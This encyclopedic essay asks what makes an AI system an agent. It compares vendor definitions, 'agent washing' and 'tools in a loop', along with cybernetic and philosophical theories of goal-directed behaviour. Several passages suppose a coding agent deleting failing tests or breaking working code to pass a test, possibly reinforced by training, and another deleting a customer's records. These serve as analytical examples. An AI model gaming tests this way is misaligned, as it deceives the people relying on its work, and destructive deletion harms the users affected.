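# What Makes an AI System an Agent: Commercial Labels, Goal-Directed Behaviour and Agency

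## What is being defined, and the cases any definition must sort

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, usually in pursuit of a goal. Computer scientists have used the word this way for decades, and since about 2023 companies have sold many products as "AI agents". Philosophers have been interested in agency for longer and mostly define it more strictly, as the capacity to act rather than merely move, change or serve as somebody's tool. No definition satisfies all three groups, and the disagreement matters most for the idea of an AI actor, meaning an AI system whose actions belong to it and not only to the people who built it or switched it on.

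Suppose a shop uses a program to handle refund emails. When an email arrives, the program asks a language model to label it "refund", "complaint" or "other". If the label is "refund", the program looks up the order, has the model write a polite reply, and sends it with the money. The company that sells this system will probably call it an AI agent. An engineer who follows the AI company Anthropic's usage would call it a workflow, because code written beforehand sets the order of the steps, and would keep "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. A philosopher is likely to ask whether anything in the system intended to pay the customer and, after learning how it works, to conclude that the shop made the payment using software. All three could agree on every fact about the program and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. The developer Willison, in *Building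 effective agents*, complains that most people who say "agent" seem to assume that everyone else shares their definition.

### Four senses of "agent"

The word "agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, "to do or to drive". *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) points out that, in this basic sense, anything that does anything is an agent. Chemists use the word this way when they speak of a bleaching agent. Four narrower senses appear in writing about AI.

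In the common-law definition DeMott gives in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control, and both consent to this arrangement. The agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that the people behind a successful Californian ballot initiative were not agents of the state, because they owed it no such duty and it did not control them. They were plainly acting with a purpose, but they lacked the required relationship with the state. Economists use a looser definition, which requires only that one party engage another to perform a service and delegate some decisions to them.

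Software does not fit the legal sense of "agent" well. Kleinberger's law textbook (2011) states that an organisation can be an agent but a machine or computer program cannot, even when it serves as an intermediary. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) trace much of the confusion to the vocabulary that law and computer science share. For a computer scientist, they write, an agent is a tool that extends what its user can do, whereas a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality.

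The best-known definition in computing comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* counts as an agent anything that one can view as taking in its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, the parts that produce effects. Their toy example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. Mathematically, an agent's behaviour is a function that assigns an action to every possible percept sequence, the complete history of what the agent has perceived. Russell and Norvig hold that someone who has specified this function has said more or less everything there is to say about the agent. The agent's internal workings are a separate matter of implementation.

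Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent is very permissive. As Franklin and Graesser (1996) noticed in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig themselves remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", though doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They offer the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and expressly not as a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else, so objecting that a calculator isn't really an agent doesn't refute the definition. The problem arises when later writers cite it as though it were meant to separate agents from non-agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, put it first in a table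 of seven key definitions from computer science.

Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings asked for more, also in 1995. Their "weak notion of agency" covers computer systems with four properties:

- autonomy: the system operates without direct intervention by humans and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
- social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people;
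- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, and does not simply respond.

The calculator does not qualify here, since it waits for somebody to press a key. Social ability, however, seems unnecessary for agency. A robot alone on the sea floor would fail that requirement because it has nobody to interact with, which suggests that the property describes the systems Wooldridge and Jennings wanted to build rather than what acting requires. Their "stronger notion" added human-like states such as belief and intention. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025), they also warned that "agent" might become a "noise term" without discussion.

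Most philosophers have used "agent" to mean a being that can act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls this the standard conception and traces it to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this view, something a person does unintentionally counts as an action only if they did it by doing something intentional. If someone turns on a light and alerts a burglar without meaning to, alerting the burglar is still an action because they turned on the light intentionally.

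### How a definition can fail

A classical definition states conditions that are individually necessary, so nothing qualifies without meeting each one, and jointly sufficient, so anything that meets them all qualifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary for human life, and birth within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a London church, as traditionally both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. A definition of "agent" is therefore wrong if something clearly acts without meeting all the conditions, or meets them all but clearly does not act.

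Franklin and Graesser tested the definitions of their day in roughly this way. They collected ten, from university laboratories and from companies such as IBM and Apple, and repeatedly used a payroll program as a test case. Pattie Maes of MIT required an agent to sense and act autonomously in a complex, changing environment so as to realise the goals its designers gave it. Franklin and Graesser could not tell whether this excluded a payroll program. IBM required "some degree of independence", and they wondered whether a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month would qualify. José Brustoloni required purposeful action in the real world, which excludes software. They suspected that each author had based the definition on the examples they had in mind, and said the same of their own.

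"Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails this test because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that watches the typing and corrects as the user types might pass. The paper acknowledges that a thermostat and a bacterium also meet every requirement, and it concedes that the class is "too large to be useful as is" until one adds further properties, such as learning or planning, to mark out subclasses.

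The paper says that concepts about the real world have fuzzy edges. That could excuse some hesitation over whether a thermostat is an agent, but the paper's definition clearly counts it as one. The weak spot in the definition seems to be the word "own".

*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "The weak spot is the word 'own'."*

Franklin and Graesser count an agenda as a system's own even if a designer put it there, so a thermostat's agenda is whatever temperature somebody set on the dial. On a stricter reading, the thermostat would not count as an agent, and perhaps no software would.

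Another response is to treat being an agent as a matter of degree instead of drawing a sharp line. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Bent also proposes a scale, but sets minimum requirements for being on it, and so still has to draw a line between agents and other systems.

### Agency, goals, autonomy and intelligence

Goal-directed behaviour tends towards an outcome, or can be predicted well by supposing that it does. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, but hardly anyone would say the marble had acted. Some philosophers think action can also occur without a prior goal, as when a person hears music and spontaneously jumps up to dance.

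Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without human direction or approval. A coding system that must ask permission before every command has little autonomy, even if it chooses which commands to propose. A thermostat that runs all winter in an empty house has more. Russell and Norvig use the word differently, to mean the extent to which a system relies on what it has perceived rather than on its designer's prior knowledge. Their example is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes in to check before pulling it inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. No human directs the wasp, but it has very little autonomy by their definition.

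Intelligence is also distinct from agency. A chess engine plays better than any human but, in ordinary use, does nothing until someone gives it a position. A bacterium cannot solve problems of that sort. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues attribute a minimal kind of agency to bacteria but not to existing artificial systems.

### What a definition is for

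Someone buying software may only want to know whether the model will choose its own steps, since that affects what to test and which permissions to grant. A definition based on software architecture is enough for this purpose and need not mention intentions. Researchers comparing results need a similar definition. Bent describes two papers from one conference that are both about "agents". One links language models together to make medical decisions, and the other trains systems to play games such as hide and seek.

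Another use for a definition of agency is predicting what a system will do. Treating a chess engine as though it wanted to win helps one guess its next move, but treating a calculator as though it had a goal does not help one predict its answer. This difference does not determine who is responsible for what either system does.

Desai and Riedl recount a case about responsibility. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to grant it. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this. Calling the chatbot an agent would have been a poor defence anyway, because on DeMott's account agency law holds principals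 responsible for what their agents do within their authority. The airline needed to establish that the chatbot was an actor in its own right, and it could not have done so by showing that the chatbot met a definition that thermostats also meet.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an intergovernmental standard, applies the term "AI actor" to "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle", including the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI. The AI actor in the Air Canada case was therefore the airline rather than its chatbot, which was an AI system.

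### Eight test cases

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher whom Bent quotes, thinks that prompting a model once clearly does not make an agent, and that a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is one. A philosopher could agree with him about the single prompt but dispute that the second system is an agent. The cases below include both extremes, along with older and simpler things that definitions of agency have had trouble classifying.

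1. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when it rises above it.
2. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever one releases it.
3. A homing torpedo steers towards the sound of a ship and corrects its course when the ship turns.
4. A swimming bacterium keeps going while its surroundings grow richer in food and changes direction more often when they do not.
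5. A chess engine examines possible continuations and returns the move that scores best.
6. A chatbot answering one question receives a text, produces a reply and stops.
7. A fixed workflow, such as the shop's refund system, calls a language model at points that a programmer chose in advance.
8. A coding agent is a language model that surrounding software, the harness, runs again and again, letting it edit files, run tests, see the results and choose its next step.

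## What companies mean by "agent"

The largest sellers of AI agents publish their own definitions, and the shop's refund system is an agent under only some of them. Four such definitions appear in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, Microsoft's *AI Agents FAQ*, *What are AI Agents?* by AWS (Amazon's cloud-computing business) and Google Cloud's *What is an AI agent?* The table applies these definitions to the refund system and to a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

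| Company | Core of the definition | One-question chatbot | Refund workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" | No | No |
| Microsoft | a system that "achieves a set goal by taking action" on what it perceives | Yes | Yes |
| AWS | a program that performs "self-directed tasks that meet predetermined goals" | Probably | Yes |
| Google Cloud | software that uses AI to "pursue goals and complete tasks on behalf of users" | Unclear | Unclear |

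Microsoft's definition is the widest. Its agents range from "simple, rule-based programs" to complex systems that learn, and Microsoft elsewhere includes "simple prompt-and-response agents". One of its examples is a program that spots student applications with missing information and sends an email. A thermostat also achieves a set goal by acting on what it senses, so it would qualify unless the term "AI" excludes it.

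AWS concedes that all software performs routine tasks autonomously, and lists eight principles that it says make AI agents special. One is continuous learning, which is supposed to distinguish agents from "static programs". Yet AWS also gives as an example of an agent a program that resets passwords when it detects certain keywords, and that program learns nothing. AWS also puts a foundation model or large language model (LLM) "at the core of any AI agent", which would exclude both the password program and AlphaZero, the game-playing system it gives as an example of an adaptable agent. Sempf (2025), in *Foundations of agentic AI on AWS*, goes further and describes an agent as something that can "act with intent", though presumably nobody at AWS thinks this is true of the password program.

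This is partly because Microsoft and AWS both borrow a list of agent types (reflex, model-based, goal-based, utility-based) that Russell and Norvig's textbook made standard. Russell and Norvig wanted a tool for analysing systems, so they could include a program with a single rule. A customer reading the same list on a vendor's website wants to know what they would be buying, and the list is too broad to help.

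Google Cloud uses "agent" in two senses. Its comparison table separates agents from assistants, which leave decisions to the user, and from bots, which follow predefined rules. But in the accompanying text, the company describes assistants as a kind of agent and lists question-answering "conversational agents" and event-driven "workflow agents" among the types.

OpenAI has the strictest written definition of the four. It requires a language model to manage the workflow, select tools as it goes and recognise when the work is complete, and it excludes simple chatbots and models that reply once. Yet the sample code in the same guide sets up Spanish, French and Italian agents that each only translate a message. "Agent" may simply be the name of a component in OpenAI's programming library, in which case customers can't infer from the name how the component behaves. Willison (2025), in *I think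 “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, calls OpenAI the biggest source of confusion he knows of. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, used the word for AI systems that work independently, while the product called "ChatGPT agent" was a tool for operating a web browser.

### The one feature they share

In 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, published *Lost in Definition*, which compares leading firms' definitions of "agent" on seven features: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning from feedback, memory, planning or reasoning, collaboration, and perception of the environment. Autonomy is the only feature that all the firms require. They emphasize the other six to different degrees or, in some cases, don't mention them.

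The companies agree that agents are autonomous, but only in a loose sense. CSIS reports that IBM and AWS both describe a spectrum that begins with simple reactive agents following strict rules. If following strict rules is enough for autonomy, a thermostat is autonomous too. The companies also disagree about whether chatbots are agents. IBM and OpenAI exclude them, whereas the consultancy McKinsey says that anyone who has used a customer service chatbot, or asked a model for a sonnet, has probably encountered a rudimentary agent.

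Another problem is that autonomy may not belong to the product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats it as a characteristic of a deployment, which depends on the model, how the user supervises it and the product's design. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave it full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. This growth didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. So if autonomy is what makes a system an agent, a customer can make a product more of an agent by changing a setting.

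### Agent washing

The research firm Gartner (2025) accuses many vendors of "agent washing", which means rebranding existing products, such as chatbots, AI assistants and software that repeats scripted office tasks, "without substantial agentic capabilities". In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors of agentic AI were real. Gartner's press release does not include its counting method, the names of the 130 vendors or a definition of an agentic capability, so outsiders cannot check the figure. The estimate is an informed opinion that relabelling was common, from a firm that sells advice on which products to choose.

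Gartner (2025) followed this in October with a survey of marketing technology leaders. Of those whose organisations were piloting or using agents, 45% thought vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. Mislabelling is one possible reason, but half of the leaders also thought their own organisations lacked the technical and data systems that agents need.

In November 2026, marketing platforms still disagreed about what the word meant. The consultant and media professor Shelly Palmer wrote that "agentic marketing" "currently means whatever the vendor selling it needs it to mean". *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the riskiest disagreement is over whether a person approves an agent's work before it goes live. Klaviyo's definition keeps human approval, while Amazon's guide removes it. Bloomreach defines agentic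 marketing as giving a system "a goal instead of a script", which is about who chooses the steps rather than who approves the work. Palmer advises buyers to ask about both, as well as whether the system learns and whom it works for.

Anthony Katsur, who runs IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body, praised the essay and said his organisation sees "APIs being relabeled as agents". (An API is an interface through which one program calls another.) Palmer tested no products and took his market figures from Gartner's June 2025 release, so his essay adds little evidence of how common relabelling is. It is better evidence that the vendors' definitions conflict, since he could compare those directly.

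### An argument against the commercial label

One can turn these complaints into an argument that commercial usage fails to define an agent:

1. Companies apply one label to systems that differ in every respect that might matter to whether they act: who chooses the steps, whether the system learns, whether it waits for a request, whether a person approves the result.
2. A system can gain or lose the label without changing.
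3. Companies apply or withhold the label according to its effect on price and publicity.
4. A definition of "agent" must pick systems out by what they are or what they do.
5. Therefore commercial usage does not define "agent".

The four companies' own pages largely support premise 1. The companies disagree about which systems count as agents, and two of them contradict themselves on this. The term's breadth alone would be no objection, since "vehicle" covers both bicycles and lorries and causes little trouble.

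The evidence for premise 2 is more mixed than critics suggest. Microsoft dropped the name of its chatbot-building tool, Power Virtual Agents, when it made the tool part of Copilot Studio, which it now advertises as a platform for building "intelligent agents". But the software also changed over that period. Microsoft's customer service products are a clearer example. "Agent" there meant a human member of the support staff until Microsoft decided that "AI agent" would "exclusively refer to autonomous agents". It then renamed the humans "customer service representatives" and shortened the name of a feature called Agent Scripts to Scripts, though neither the staff nor their scripts had changed. However, Microsoft had been using "agent" for the staff in its older sense of someone who acts for a company. Microsoft also hasn't kept strictly to its rule. When it announced a batch of agents that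 included a meeting summariser, the trade publication Techzine noted that it was stretching the term, because not all of them were truly autonomous.

Premise 3 is about vendors' motives. CSIS says a vendor might call basic automation an agent to sell a modest tool as a transformational one, or call a powerful tool-using system a simple assistant to avoid scrutiny. Both motives seem plausible, but CSIS names no company that did either. The argument does not need this premise, because if a product can gain or lose the label without changing, the label does not track what the product is.

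### Harm to buyers, and the shifting of blame

CSIS is mostly concerned with defence purchasing, where officials may request "agentic capabilities" without specifying what the system must do. The shop could make the same mistake if it invites offers for a "refund agent". One supplier might offer the fixed workflow, while another offers a model that has access to the payments system and decides for itself how to investigate each claim. Both meet the request, so the shop may end up comparing them on price. But the workflow mainly needs a check on how often the model mislabels an email, whereas the other system could take a sequence of steps that nobody foresaw, and needs much broader tests and tighter permissions. CSIS points out that buyers may get either a glorified chatbot or more autonomy than they realised. It wants suppliers to classify products by their place in an organisation's work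 and the authority they hold.

The other harm concerns responsibility. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, rather than a property a model has to some degree. They say the attribution depends on the observer and the social setting, and brings accountability with it. A company therefore has an incentive to convince the public that its models are agents, because blame can then shift from the company to an opaque neural network.

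A tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to disclaim responsibility for its chatbot, so the word "agent" may be less useful to companies in court than in public. Its effect on the public is also uncertain. Timaite and Castelle base their case on social theory and on how AI researchers have written about agency since the mid-1990s. This evidence can show that companies have an incentive to call their software an agent, but not whether people blame them less when they do.

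Timaite and Castelle's theory also makes their complaint harder to state. If something is an agent because people treat it as one, a successful enough advertising campaign would make the software an agent, and the public would not obviously be wrong to blame it. Timaite and Castelle look to regulators, who could grant or refuse a "social licence" to systems that companies present as agents, which would take the decision away from the seller. But the regulator would still need reasons for refusing, and a reason such as "it cannot form intentions" relies on the kind of property the theory was meant to do without.

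### The engineers' reply: tools in a loop

The word "agent" can have a clear definition even if some companies misuse it. Gartner's accusation of mislabelling presupposes that some systems deserve the name. The best reply on behalf of industry is therefore that its engineers mean something definite by "agent", however its marketing departments use the word.

Willison was for a long time one of the doubters. He collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter and had a language model sort them, which produced 13 groups. In September 2025 he concluded that engineers had at last settled on something close enough to a shared meaning: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The loop works like this:

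1. The harness gives the model an instruction and a description of the available tools, such as a search function or a program that runs tests.
2. The model writes a request to use one of the tools.
3. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model receives the longer conversation and writes either another request or a final answer.

In OpenAI's programming library, the loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, or when it calls a tool reserved for the final output. Developers can also set a maximum number of turns. The growing conversation acts as short-term memory, so Willison sees no need to make memory a separate requirement.

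Anthropic had already reached a similar view. In December 2024, its engineers Schluntz and Zhang distinguished agents from workflows, recommending workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps are needed. The following September, Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* shortened the company's definition of agents to "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" and reported that the field was converging on this definition.

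The argument against the commercial label does not apply to the engineers' definition, because premise 2 is false of it. Renaming a product does not give it a loop, and anyone who can read the code can check whether the model or the programmer determines the next step.

However, the boundary is less sharp than the slogan suggests. Schluntz and Zhang's workflows include one in which a central model directs a good deal of the process, breaking a task into parts that nobody specified in advance and handing them to other models. The software company LangChain, whose definition Bent quotes, calls a system an agent if it "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application", meaning the order in which its steps run. The refund system arguably meets this definition because the model's label determines which branch of the code runs next, but it would still be a workflow under Anthropic's distinction.

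Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy starts from the position that "agent" has "no agreed-upon definition", and counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic dropped the loop from its definition because it could observe individual uses of tools by its customers' systems but could not reliably link them into whole sessions. The study calls its definition compatible with both Willison's and Russell and Norvig's. They are compatible in the sense that Claude Code satisfies all three, but a model that makes one database query at a point the programmer chose would satisfy Anthropic's definition and Russell and Norvig's, but not Willison's.

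### The eight cases

| Case | LLM agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | It has a loop, but no language model |
| Marble in a bowl | No | It has no model, tools or loop |
| Homing torpedo | No | It has a loop, but no language model |
| Bacterium | No | It senses and responds repeatedly, but has no language model |
| Chess engine | No | It searches many positions, but has no language model |
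| Chatbot answering one question | No | It replies once and uses no tools |
| Fixed workflow | No | A programmer chose the steps |
| Coding agent | Yes | The model requests tools, sees the results and continues |

The definition works well for the last three cases. It separates systems that many vendors group together, and its classification of the single prompt matches Andrew Ng's.

The first five cases fail mainly because they contain no language model. Willison is defining "LLM agent", which is engineering jargon, so he can reasonably leave bacteria out. But he excludes them by stipulation, which is no reason to think that a bacterium does not act or that a language model helps a thing to act. Without the word "LLM", his definition would no longer separate many of these cases. A torpedo, for example, uses its rudder repeatedly, responding each time to what it hears, until it hits the ship.

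The definition therefore depends on the word "goal", which Willison explains very briefly as meaning that the loop has a stopping condition. A stopping condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a goal in the ordinary sense. The thermostat never finishes its work, but if it has a goal, that goal is the temperature on the dial. A harness may also stop a coding agent after fifty turns, even though the system was not trying to reach the fiftieth turn. Suppose a programmer asks the coding agent to make all the tests pass, and it deletes the tests that fail. The loop stops, and the system has achieved its goal on one reading of the instruction but failed completely on another. Choosing between these readings requires an account of what a goal is and what gives a system one goal rather than another, which is the subject of the next two sections.

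The definition also doesn't settle whose act the result is. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's records while fixing a bug. The model requested the deletion, the harness carried it out, and the user had permitted commands of that kind. The system meets the definition because it ran tools in a loop, whether the deletion was its own act, the user's, or that of the company that sold it.

Willison would not attribute agency to the software. He writes that humans can form their own goals and intentions and take responsibility for what they do, while AI agents "can do nothing of the sort". He cites a 1979 IBM training slide, which states that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. Accountability seems to be the wrong test for acting, since a dog that steals a sausage has done something even though nobody can hold it accountable as they would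 an employee. His claim about goals is more relevant, but it fits awkwardly with his own definition of an agent. He considered adding that the goal must be "set by a user" and decided against it, because in products such as Claude Code one language model can already set the goal for another. One could say that such a goal still belongs to the person who typed the first instruction, or to the model that set it, but the loop is the same in both cases.

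## Goal-directed behaviour defined by its pattern or its history

Whether the coding agent that deleted the failing tests succeeded depends on what its goal was. The programmer can report what the programmer wanted, but that may not be what the system was aiming at. Several scientists and philosophers have held that a system's goal is a fact about the system, which observers can discover or get wrong. Some of them look for this fact in the pattern of the system's behaviour and others in its history. (Daniel Dennett's rival view ties goals to how well an observer can predict the system by ascribing them.)

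### Purpose as the correction of error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (teleology is the study of ends and goals), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose using only an object's inputs and outputs, leaving aside its internal structure. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The device was unsuccessful, but working on it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

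In the broad sense, feedback occurs whenever some of a machine's output returns to it as input, as in some amplifiers. Negative feedback is more specific. The machine's distance from a goal, its error, controls what it does next, and what it does next reduces the error. A homing torpedo works this way. Suppose it has a microphone on each side of its nose:

1. The ship's engines make a noise, which the left microphone picks up more loudly than the right.
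2. The difference in loudness shows how far the torpedo is pointing away from the ship. This is the error.
3. The steering mechanism turns the rudder so that the torpedo swings left, and turns it further if the difference is larger.
4. As the torpedo comes round, the difference shrinks and the rudder straightens.
5. If the ship changes course, the difference reappears and the torpedo turns again.

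The torpedo's present error causes it to steer, so the explanation doesn't require the future collision to act backwards in time. If someone connected the rudder the wrong way round, the same parts would produce positive feedback, and every error would send the torpedo further off course. Negative feedback can also fail by correcting too strongly. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, and swings more and more widely until it misses. They compare this to the way the hands of patients with damage to the cerebellum swing when they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

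"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", but denies that all machines are. A gun may serve a purpose, but it works just as well when fired at random. A clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock's movement isn't directed towards any particular final state. A marble in a bowl would probably not qualify either, because the paper limits purpose to "active" behaviour, in which the object is itself the source of the energy, and the marble's energy comes from whoever lifted it.

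The snake's strike at a frog is harder to classify because it is so fast that no signal from the frog could alter it once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the strike purposeful but not "teleological", a term they reserve for behaviour under continuing correction. Yet they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two statements seem consistent only if what the snake saw before it struck counts as feedback, but then a carefully aimed gun would seem purposeful too.

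### Many routes to one outcome

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and the philosopher Ernest Nagel in 1961 gave accounts of goal-directed behaviour that did not depend on a particular kind of mechanism. Tugby explains in *Teleology* that accounts of this type rely on two features of behaviour. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it corrects its course when something disturbs it.

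Nagel stated this more formally. Take a system *S*, an outcome *G*, and parts *A*, *B* and *C* whose states affect whether *S* is in *G*. Suppose *S* is in *G*, and *A* then changes in a way that would take *S* out of *G* if the other parts stayed as they were. *S* is "directively organized" towards *G* if *B* or *C* changes to compensate, so that *S* stays in *G* or heads back to it. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives an example in which *G* is a concentration of about 90% water in a mammal's blood. After the animal drinks, its kidneys take more water out of the blood and its muscles release less into it.

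The account usefully allows for degrees of goal-directedness, since one system may compensate for many more disturbances than another. A thermostat can compensate for a cold night or an open window but not for a power cut. The account can also be tested without knowing the mechanism. An investigator can launch the torpedo from different places, move the ship, add a current, and see whether the torpedo still reaches the ship.

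### Trying to exclude the marble

The marble also passes these tests. It is plastic because it ends up at the bottom wherever it is released inside the bowl, and persistent because it returns there after being flicked up the side. Nagel saw that nearly every process that returns to an equilibrium would then count as goal-directed, so the term would no longer distinguish anything.

He therefore added that the variables controlling the system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. His example was the Watt governor, a device whose spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the engine's steam supply. If someone unhitches the governor from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Likewise, if someone cuts the wire between the torpedo's microphones and its rudder,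 any error is compatible with any rudder angle.

The marble lacks this independence. In a spherical bowl, let *θ* be the angle between the marble's position and the lowest point, measured from the sphere's centre. Gravity pulls the marble back along the surface with a force of *mg* sin *θ*, where *m* is its mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. By the laws of mechanics, the value of *θ* therefore determines the force.

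Bedau tries several readings of Nagel's condition and rejects them all. If the condition requires only two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band meets it, because temperature alters the band's length independently of gravity. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet meets it, but adding a magnet surely does not give a pendulum a goal. If it requires the disturbing and restoring forces to be independent of each other, it excludes too much, because in any working goal-directed system the restoring forces balance the disturbing ones.

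Nagel later revised the condition to disregard any balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that the marble then meets the condition again. If the bowl is shattered, the marble no longer returns, so the balance depended on the bowl's structure, just as the engine's steady speed depended on the governor.

This last objection seems weaker than the others. Cutting the torpedo's wire leaves one part that still detects the error and another that can still steer, whereas shattering the bowl leaves no part that can do either. Requiring a separate detector and corrector would exclude the marble and the magnetic pendulum, but that amounts to requiring a feedback mechanism, and Nagel wanted a condition that did not mention mechanisms.

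Bedau thinks goal-directed behaviour must also involve value. The marble's return to the bottom benefits nobody. If an animal kept its balance with a marble-like organ, the same rolling would benefit the animal and be part of a goal-directed system. Making goals depend on benefits is hard to accept in the case of the torpedo. A torpedo that broke loose after a war and followed a passing ferry would benefit nobody, but it would still be homing on the ferry.

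A simpler response is to accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree, since it recovers only from disturbances that leave it inside the bowl. Tugby wonders why defenders of the account have been so reluctant to do this. Accepting it matters little if the aim is to describe behaviour, but it would matter more if pursuing a goal were enough to make something an agent.

### The cat and the empty mousehole

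*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) sets out a different problem, raised by Israel Scheffler. A cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole seems to be waiting for a mouse. Yet there is no mouse whose signals could correct the cat's behaviour, and the cat does not reach the outcome by any route, let alone several.

If the theorist drops the requirement that the outcome must occur, Scheffler's second objection, the "difficulty of multiple goals", applies. Crouching is consistent with trying to catch either a mouse or a bird, and the crouching alone doesn't show which goal the animal has.

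Considering what the cat would do in other circumstances does not reliably identify its goal. The cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, but Scheffler points out that it would also go after a bowl of cream, so this test makes cream a goal of the crouching as well. The test can also miss the real goal. Tugby imagines an owner who would offer the cat salmon at the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would ignore the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one.

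Adding the condition that the cat would catch the mouse if nothing interfered does not help, because nobody could list every possible interference. Defining interference as whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse makes the condition trivial, since it would then be equally true of a sleeping cat.

These objections weaken the definition more than the method. If a ship releases a noisy decoy and the torpedo follows it, an investigator learns that the torpedo is organised to reach loud noises, whatever the navy intended. Similarly, an investigator can give the coding agent a faulty test that only incorrect code would pass. If the agent breaks working code to pass the test, "make the tests pass" describes its goal better than "make the software work". Such experiments can rule out some candidate goals, but they do not establish what it is to have a goal.

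### Behaviour that occurs because of what it tends to produce

Larry Wright looked to the past instead. Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, gives the formula from his 1976 book. A system *S* does *B* for the sake of *G* if and only if:

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

The second clause excludes the ordinary marble. Rolling tends to take it to the bottom, but it rolls because of gravity, and the fact that rolling leads to the bottom does not help explain why it rolls. The formula also works for the empty mousehole. The cat crouches there because crouching by mouseholes tends to produce mice, even if no mouse comes today. Cream does not count as the cat's goal, because crouching by mouseholes does not tend to produce it.

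The word "because" can cover several kinds of history. Bacteria that changed direction when food grew scarcer left more descendants, so natural selection explains why bacteria now swim as they do. A cat may have learned to wait at mouseholes because it caught mice that way before. Engineers chose the torpedo's steering mechanism because it tends to bring torpedoes to ships.

A coding agent's history can include both design and training. If its developers rewarded it for passing tests, training may have strengthened a habit of deleting tests because deletion tends to produce a pass. On Wright's account, the agent would then delete tests for the sake of passing, whatever the programmer had in mind. But a behaviour's history often fits more than one goal. Waiting at mouseholes, for example, brought the cat both mice and a full stomach. Similarly, careful editing tends to produce working code,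 which usually passes its tests, so training may have strengthened the habit because it tends to produce either result.

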